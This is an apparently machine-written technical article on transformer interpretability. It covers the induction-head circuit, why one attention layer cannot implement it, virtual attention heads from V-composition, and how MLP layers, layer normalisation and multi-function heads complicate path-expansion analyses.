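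### Why one layer is not enough

A single first-layer head can't match on the token before the source, but this doesn't quite prove that a one-layer model can't do induction, since several heads together can do things that their separate tables don't suggest. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves a limit that covers any combination of heads. If a one-layer transformer with h heads, m dimensions and p bits of precision solves the task on all inputs of length n, the product hmp must grow at least in proportion to n. With two layers, a fixed number of heads and dimensions is enough, with precision proportional to log n, so the one-layer model has to be exponentially larger.

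The proof turns the transformer into a way of sending messages. Alice has a string of k bits, f_1 to f_k, and Bob has a position i*. Alice sends Bob one message, from which he must work out the bit at that position. Because she doesn't know which bit he needs, her message must contain at least k bits. Now let the two of them build an input for the transformer:

e_1 f_1 e_2 f_2 … e_k f_k ?

Bob chooses the e tokens, which are all 0 except for a "?" at position i*. The final "?" therefore has one earlier occurrence, immediately before the bit Bob needs, so a model that solves the induction task outputs that bit.

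An attention head's output is a weighted average over all the tokens. Alice can compute the total weight of her own tokens and the average over them, and Bob can do the same for his. For each head, she only has to send him her average and the logarithm of her total weight, which takes a number of bits proportional to mp. For h heads, the length of the message is proportional to hmp, and it must be at least k = (n − 1)/2 bits. The argument fails for two layers because the first layer can write Bob's tokens into Alice's positions, so she can no longer compute her part alone.

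The theorem describes how the required model size grows with context length, and it doesn't rule out a one-layer solution for the models in the 2021 paper. With 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit numbers, hmp is about 147,000, far more than a context of a few thousand tokens requires. The finding that such models don't form induction heads in practice is empirical and doesn't follow from the theorem.

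### From small models to large ones

Much of that empirical work comes from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), which proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to predict better when it has more of a text as context. The paper measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token, in 34 models of up to 13 billion parameters.

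For small models their evidence was causal. Removing heads one at a time showed that almost all in-context learning in small attention-only models came from induction heads. In small models with MLP layers, the heads clearly contributed, but it was less certain that they were the main cause. Another experiment tested the need for K-composition by changing the architecture. Each head's key became a learned mixture of the current token's key and the previous token's:

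σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1}

Here σ(α) is a trainable number between 0 and 1. This directly gives a head the information that a previous-token head would otherwise have to supply. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, which they otherwise have little of, and deeper models developed it earlier in training.

For large models, the evidence was mostly correlational. Induction heads appeared between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and in-context learning rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 in the same window. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models, and most of the models saw the same data in the same order, so some other change in that window could have caused the improvement.

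Three years later, researchers could examine the mechanism in a production model. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, repeats a name from earlier in a prompt. The first sentence of the prompt is about visits to "Aunt Sally", the second breaks off after the word "Aunt", and the model continues with "Sally". Anthropic's earlier method couldn't explain why the model attended to "Sally" because it froze the attention patterns.

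To find out, Kamath and colleagues expanded the attention scores as in the two-layer model, with features in place of heads. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that express a vector as a sum of a few active features, to write the residual stream at each position as Σ_a z_a f_a plus a bias and an error. Here f_a is a feature's direction and z_a its strength. A query feature a and a key feature b then contribute

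z_a z_b f_a^T W_QK f_b

to the attention score. The team call these contributions QK attributions.

Both steps of the induction circuit appeared, though in a less literal form. One group of heads carried information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", where it became a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle. These heads served as the previous-token head, but their attention scores came mostly from "first name" features on the query side interacting with "title before a name" features on the key side. A second group attended from the last "Aunt" to "Sally". Their scores came partly from a general tendency to attend to names and partly from a specific tendency to attend to the names of aunts and uncles.

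The team then intervened on the heads that carried the most information from "Sally" to the last "Aunt", roughly 3–10% of all heads. They suppressed the aunt-or-uncle features at "Sally", but only in the part of the computation that determines where these heads attend. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts. When they held the other heads' attention patterns fixed, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many heads for the same effect, probably because other heads otherwise compensate when the main ones stop attending.

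When the first sentence contained "Aunt Mary Sue" and the text ended with "Aunt Mary", the textbook match also appeared, with a "Mary" feature in the query interacting with a "token after Mary" feature in the key. The aunt-or-uncle features contributed separately. These case studies give causal evidence about induction in a large model, but they don't show how much of its in-context learning works this way. The method also explains attention scores rather than the final attention pattern, in which positions compete. The analysis ignored word order, which would matter if the text mentioned two aunts.

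*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the same model, found that induction heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in middle layers match more loosely, for example across languages or between "aunt" and "uncle". One head matches rhymes. At the end of a line finishing in "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream", because a feature for the vowel sound in the query matches a "newline after this sound" feature in the key. In Olah's notation, X is now a sound. The OV circuit still copies the line break as a literal induction head's would, so only the QK circuit differs.

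### Circuits that depart from the textbook

Small models trained on artificial tasks show which parts of the circuit depend on the architecture and the data. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer models on sequences from Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. Each chain had 10 states, and they varied the number of different chains in the training data.

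With more than about 94 chains, the model abruptly formed an induction circuit, which estimates the probabilities by averaging over what followed earlier occurrences of the current state. In a simplified attention-only version, the second layer's scores had separate adjustable weights for no composition, Q only, K only, and both. Training moved only the K-only weight away from zero, as the textbook account predicts. In the full model, however, the queries, keys and values ran mainly through the first MLP layer. An induction head doesn't need this MLP path, and an expansion with only attention paths would miss it.

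With fewer chains, the model learned a different mechanism. The first layer still attended to the previous state, but the second averaged information from the whole sequence into a vector that identified the chain, and the last MLP layer used this vector to retrieve memorised probabilities. When Gibson and colleagues transplanted the vector from one sequence into another, the model predicted according to the first sequence's chain. A model can therefore have a previous-token head and learn well in context without using induction heads.

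Changing the prediction task can also change the kind of composition that induction heads use. Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, studied small attention-only diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens using the text on both sides. Every masked position starts with the same embedding, so an induction head can't build a useful query from it. First-layer heads add information about the previous and next tokens at both the masked position and the position of the answer. The second layer then matches the two positions, using Q- and K-composition together. This combined term contributed between 2.7 and 8.3 to the induction heads' attention scores, while every other term stayed below 2.4.

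As in ordinary language models, induction required at least two layers. It worked about equally well whether the matching passage came before or after the mask. Catruna and Radoi also built prompts in which the tokens to the left and right of the mask pointed to different answers. The models gave the two answers nearly equal probability, and removing the main previous-token head shifted the prediction towards the answer that the right-hand token pointed to.

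## Virtual attention heads and the limits of path expansion in deep models

Induction heads rely on K-composition. V-composition is the one kind in which two heads act like a third, and the algebra shows why. Hold the attention patterns fixed and apply an earlier head h1, then a later head h2. Each is a tensor product, so the factors multiply side by side:

(A^h2 ⊗ W_OV^h2) · (A^h1 ⊗ W_OV^h1) = (A^h2 A^h1) ⊗ (W_OV^h2 W_OV^h1)

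The result has the same form as a single head. The product A^h2 A^h1 is a valid attention pattern, because multiplying two matrices with nonnegative entries and rows that sum to 1 gives another such matrix. The product W_OV^h2 W_OV^h1 is an output-value matrix whose rank is no higher than that of either head's matrix. Elhage and colleagues call the pair a virtual attention head.

Q- and K-composition produce no such term in the logits, because h1's influence becomes part of A^h2, and multiplying matrices cannot separate it out.

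For example, suppose h1 and h2 each give 0.8 of their attention to the previous token and 0.2 to the current one. The virtual head gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 to the token two back. It can reach the token one back in two ways, which together give 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, and it gives 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to the current token. It therefore attends mainly two tokens back, but less sharply than h1 or h2 attends to the previous token.

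GPT-2 small has a less mechanical example. In the V-composition that Merullo and colleagues studied, duplicate-token head 3.0 attends from the second "John" to the first, and inhibition head 7.9 attends from the end of the sentence to the second "John". The product of their attention patterns attends from the end of the sentence to the first "John".

A virtual head has no QK circuit of its own, so it can't do everything a real head can. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) points out that the causal mask, which stops positions from attending to later ones, makes it hard for virtual heads to act as induction heads. In "D urs ley … D urs", the obvious route would move information from "ley" to the first "urs" and then to the second, but the mask blocks the first step because "ley" comes after the first "urs". K-composition avoids the problem by marking "ley" with the token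 before it.

### Why virtual heads might matter

Elhage and colleagues gave two reasons to expect virtual heads to be important in larger models. The first is that they can express useful patterns. If one head attends to the subject of a clause and a later head attends to the previous clause, together they can attend to the subject of the previous clause. The team often saw heads that attend to the previous token but not heads that attend two tokens back, perhaps because virtual heads already supply whatever is useful from that position.

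The second reason is their number. With attention frozen, a path can skip each layer or go through any one of its H heads, so L layers give (1 + H)^L terms. Two layers of 12 heads give 169: the direct path, 24 single heads and 144 virtual heads. Twelve such layers give about 2.3 × 10^13. Of these terms, 144 go through one head, 9,504 through two and 380,160 through three, while more than three quarters go through eleven or twelve.

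Each real head also has 64 or more dimensions for moving information but only one attention pattern, which is wasteful for a small job such as checking whether a text is in the past tense. Virtual heads could do many small jobs without using a whole head for each.

However, a model can't set its virtual heads independently. All 144 in the two-layer example are products of the same 24 heads, so changing one head changes 12 virtual heads. *Rewirable Circuits in Transformers with Loom Attention* (2026) describes a related restriction on virtual weights, the direct connections between what one head writes and what another reads. If all heads share the same dimensions of the residual stream, any writer can connect to any reader. But connecting writer 1 to reader 1 and writer 3 to reader 3 at the same token also connects writer 1 to reader 3 and writer 3 to reader 1. If groups of heads use separate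 dimensions, the groups don't interfere with each other, but they can't connect to each other either. A model can avoid this restriction by using more heads, but the paper proves that the number needed per reader can grow in proportion to the number of writers.

The size of the expansion also depends on what one counts. Gibson and colleagues expanded their two-layer model, which had MLP layers, into 23 connections between components instead of a list of end-to-end paths. The number of connections grows much more slowly with depth than the number of paths. If every attention or MLP layer counts as one component, a twelve-layer model has 325 connections but 2^24, or about 17 million, end-to-end paths. Listing connections is manageable, but it doesn't show which combinations of them matter.

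### Removing virtual heads from a model

The composition scores for the two-layer model in the 2021 paper had shown no significant V-composition. But 144 weak virtual heads could still matter in aggregate, so Elhage and colleagues removed them all and measured the effect on the loss. Virtual heads exist only in the expanded equations, so there is no single activation to set to zero. The team got around this by running the model several times:

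1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with those patterns fixed. Save each head's output, but add zero to the residual stream in its place. The loss is that of the direct path alone.
3. Run it again with the same patterns, adding the outputs saved in step 2. Those outputs were computed from the embeddings alone, so this loss includes the direct path and single heads. Save the new head outputs.
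4. Repeat, each time adding the outputs saved in the previous run. Each repetition allows paths with one more head.

In a toy model with one number in its residual stream, the embedding is 1, h1 multiplies what it reads by 2, and h2 multiplies what it reads by 3. The full model gives 1 + 2 + 9 = 12, where h2's output of 9 is the sum of 3 from the embedding and 6 from the virtual head.

| Step | Added for h1 | Added for h2 | Final value | Paths included |
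|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Direct path |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 | Direct path and single heads |
| 4 | 2 | 9 | 12 | All, including the virtual head |

The results of steps 3 and 4 differ by 6, which is the virtual head's contribution. In a real model, the researchers compare losses instead. The method takes little compute, since a twelve-layer model needs only 14 runs to cover all 2.3 × 10^13 terms, but it measures only the combined effect of all paths of a given length.

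In the two-layer model, the virtual heads had "a pretty small marginal effect". The team concluded that anyone trying to understand such a model should focus on the direct path and single heads, especially those in the second layer. This measurement is better evidence than the original composition scores, because it captures the effect on predictions and the bug in the scores didn't affect it.

The result does not measure Q- and K-composition. The saved patterns come from the complete model, so an induction head still attends to the right token in step 3 even though its query and key no longer matter. Elhage and colleagues note that variants of the algorithm could isolate these two kinds of composition. They also suggest that virtual heads may matter more in larger models. The importance of virtual heads varies even among small models, since Adhikari's two-layer model for indirect object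 identification depended heavily on V-composition.

### MLP layers and layer normalisation

Path expansion works because attention layers are linear once their attention patterns are frozen. MLP layers are nonlinear, so when two paths meet at an MLP neuron, their combined effect can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Take a neuron that outputs its input if positive and 0 otherwise. If one path contributes 3 and another contributes −2, the neuron outputs 1. Treating the paths separately would give 3 + 0 = 3.

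Part of the method survives. The input to the first MLP layer is still a sum of paths from tokens, with the matrix W_I that feeds its neurons in place of W_U:

W_I W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_I W_OV^h W_E

The first term shows each token's direct effect on each neuron, and the others show its effect through a head. The last MLP layer's neurons also have a simple linear effect on the logits, if we ignore layer normalisation. But researchers can't multiply straight through the layer, so they have to work out what its neurons represent.

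The missing MLP layers usually hold two thirds of the parameters in a transformer's layers. With a residual stream of width d, the query, key, value and output matrices of an attention layer have 4d² parameters in total, while the two matrices of an MLP layer with the usual 4d neurons have 8d². Many heads also read from or write to MLP layers, so less than one third can be understood from attention alone. Virtual heads still exist in such a model, because the residual stream carries h1's output past the MLP layer unchanged. But h2 also reads whatever the MLP layer computed from that output, and the virtual head leaves this out.

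Layer normalisation causes a subtler problem. Before each layer reads a vector, it subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. Everything can be folded into neighbouring weights except the division, which multiplies each path by a number that depends on the text, the position and the layer.

Suppose the factor is 1/2 on entering h1's layer and 1/4 on entering h2's. A path through h1 alone is multiplied by 1/2, a path through h2 alone by 1/4, and the virtual head by 1/8. The virtual head's weights therefore can't show how important it is compared with a single head, or with a virtual head from other layers. Comparisons at one reading point are safer. *Rewirable Circuits in Transformers with Loom Attention* proves that the normalisation rescales everything written at a token by a common factor, so it doesn't change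 the relative sizes of two heads' contributions there.

The same issue affects the removal algorithm. Its published steps fix the attention patterns but don't mention the normalisation factors. If these are recomputed in each run, removing the virtual heads also slightly rescales the paths that remain.

### One attention layer at a time

Anthropic's later work handles MLP layers with attribution graphs, which describe how a model processed one prompt. The nodes are features, and an edge shows how much one feature contributed to another. The first graphs used transcoders, trained substitutes for MLP layers that do the same computation with a few active features. With attention frozen, the influence between transcoder features is linear. An edge between features several layers apart sums over every path through the heads in between, so it includes the effects of virtual heads but doesn't show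 them separately.

Kamath and colleagues wanted to know which heads were responsible for each edge, in order to explain why those heads attended where they did. The number of head paths grows exponentially with the distance between two features, so splitting an edge into paths was impractical. They considered three ways of placing features more densely:

- Replace attention layers with multi-token transcoders, whose features move between positions using a combination of heads.
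- Train sparse autoencoders on the output of each attention layer.
- Train sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer.

They chose the third because the other two accumulated errors from layer to layer. Each edge now joins adjacent layers and crosses only one attention layer. Several heads in that layer may still share the edge, and each gets credit equal to

z_s z_t (f_t^T W_OV^h f_s) A^h_ts

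where s and t are the source and target features, z their strengths and f their directions, and A^h_ts is the attention from the target's position to the source's. Adding this up over the heads gives the part of the edge that runs through attention.

This removes virtual heads from the description without measuring them. When two heads compose through their values, the graph shows two edges with at least one feature between them. If that feature is easy to interpret, it is more informative than a virtual head because it shows what information passed between the heads. But the graph doesn't show how much the pair contributes as a unit, or whether virtual heads are important in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Kamath and colleagues suggest that a search algorithm might find the important longer paths.

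This choice lets the method credit individual heads, but it loses the linear treatment of MLP layers that transcoders had provided. Edges between adjacent layers now include the effect of the original MLP layer, which is nonlinear, so the method has to approximate that effect around the values on one prompt. The team warn that the resulting attributions may be hard to interpret or may hold only for that prompt.

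### Large connections that do nothing

Another way to reduce the number of paths is to keep only the large ones, but a virtual weight's size was a poor guide to its helpfulness in the one-layer model from *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. The paper distinguishes a weight's effectiveness, which is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, from its helpfulness, which is how much removing it raises the loss. Helpful and harmful weights both occurred at every size.

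Removing weights by effectiveness worked better. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, and within each family the best helpful weights were at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. But many other weights made small contributions, so keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take an estimated 2.4% of the virtual weights. That is about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model.

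The study also shows why reading paths one at a time can mislead. When the model completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E", none of its three main paths ranks "E" first. The direct path scores " Mrs" highest, the attention path "ely", and the MLP path "ATION". "E" wins because it scores fairly high on all three. In another case, the direct and attention paths carried nearly opposite position signals to a feature that is active on line breaks. These signals added up to a roughly constant amount, although the feature's largest positive weights came from token positions, which suggested that position determined when it was active.

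This model has only one layer, so it has no virtual heads to test. But there is little reason to expect their weights to be cleaner than a single head's. A virtual head's matrix passes through the crowded residual stream one more time, so unrelated information can interfere at one more point.

### Whether heads are the right parts to compose

A virtual head is a useful unit only if the two heads that compose it are useful units themselves. Luger and colleagues built HeadVis, a tool for examining what a head does across varied text, and found that heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku often do more than a single task suggests. One early head was known for helping the model track the width of lines, by attending from one line break to an earlier one. It also joins the parts of split words, attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", and the parts of years, attending from "776" to "1"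 in "1776". The strong attention between parts of years stops after 1986, a cutoff the team found only by trying each year in turn.

These three jobs account for most of what the head does. A composition score or virtual head computed from the head's full matrices mixes all three, even if the later head uses only one. The model itself can still keep the jobs separate, because a head can write the output of each job in a different direction and later layers can read those directions separately.

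Not every head splits up this way. Kamath and colleagues studied a head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions. HeadVis showed that it also works on sentiment classification and dialogue, and it seems to copy whatever content the model has marked as relevant. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one general function, but they looked at only a few examples and aren't fully convinced.

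HeadVis also revealed a case where composition explains attention that otherwise looks senseless. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a head that often picks out places that don't belong together attends from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had attended from that "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and written Zambia features to the "a" position. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the later head's attention from 0.87 to 0.08. The researchers found this K-composition by tracing one puzzling example back to its source, without listing paths.

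A single job can also involve several heads. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested this in *Progress on Attention* (2025), a set of preliminary results from Anthropic, using multi-token transcoders on an 18-layer model. When they restricted each feature to one head, the transcoders usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. The restricted features also attended between seemingly unrelated tokens more often. In a separate test, one sparse autoencoder trained on the values of two layers together needed about half as many active features as two trained separately. Some of the information that attention moves therefore seems to be spread across layers as well as heads.

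*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* examines this spread in the weights of a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The researchers split each weight matrix into simple subcomponents, trained so that the model needs as few as possible on any input. They did not require a subcomponent to stay within one head, and most had substantial weights in several heads. This held for the value and output matrices as well as the query and key matrices.

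Previous-token attention is the clearest case. A single pair of query and key subcomponents produces this behaviour in several heads of the second layer, although one head in that layer gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token and researchers would normally call it the previous-token head. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had it. The heads mostly read different parts of the residual stream, so together they may move more information than one head could.

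Luger and colleagues, writing at almost the same time, said they had no confirmed example of a feature spread over several heads in a real large language model. The two findings are compatible, because the model in question is small and previous-token attention is easy to recognise in a single head. Luger and colleagues were looking for behaviour that becomes clear only when several heads are viewed together.

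The algebra still works if heads aren't the right units for analysing a model. If each output-value matrix is a sum of subcomponents, the product of two such matrices is a sum over pairs of subcomponents, and each pair has the same attention pattern A^h2 A^h1. One could therefore build virtual heads from subcomponents and keep only the pairs that are active on a given text. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* mentions such structures but doesn't study them.

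It does trace one case of attention layers working in series. Given "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. The second layer's attention moves information about the opening bracket to "v". This information helps form a query in the third layer, which looks for an opening bracket and retrieves more detail about its type. Removing the second layer's attention output at "v" lowers the probability of ">" to 0.015, and removing the third layer's lowers it to 0.02. The layers are linked at least partly through the query, so this is a case of Q-composition, which a virtual head can't represent.
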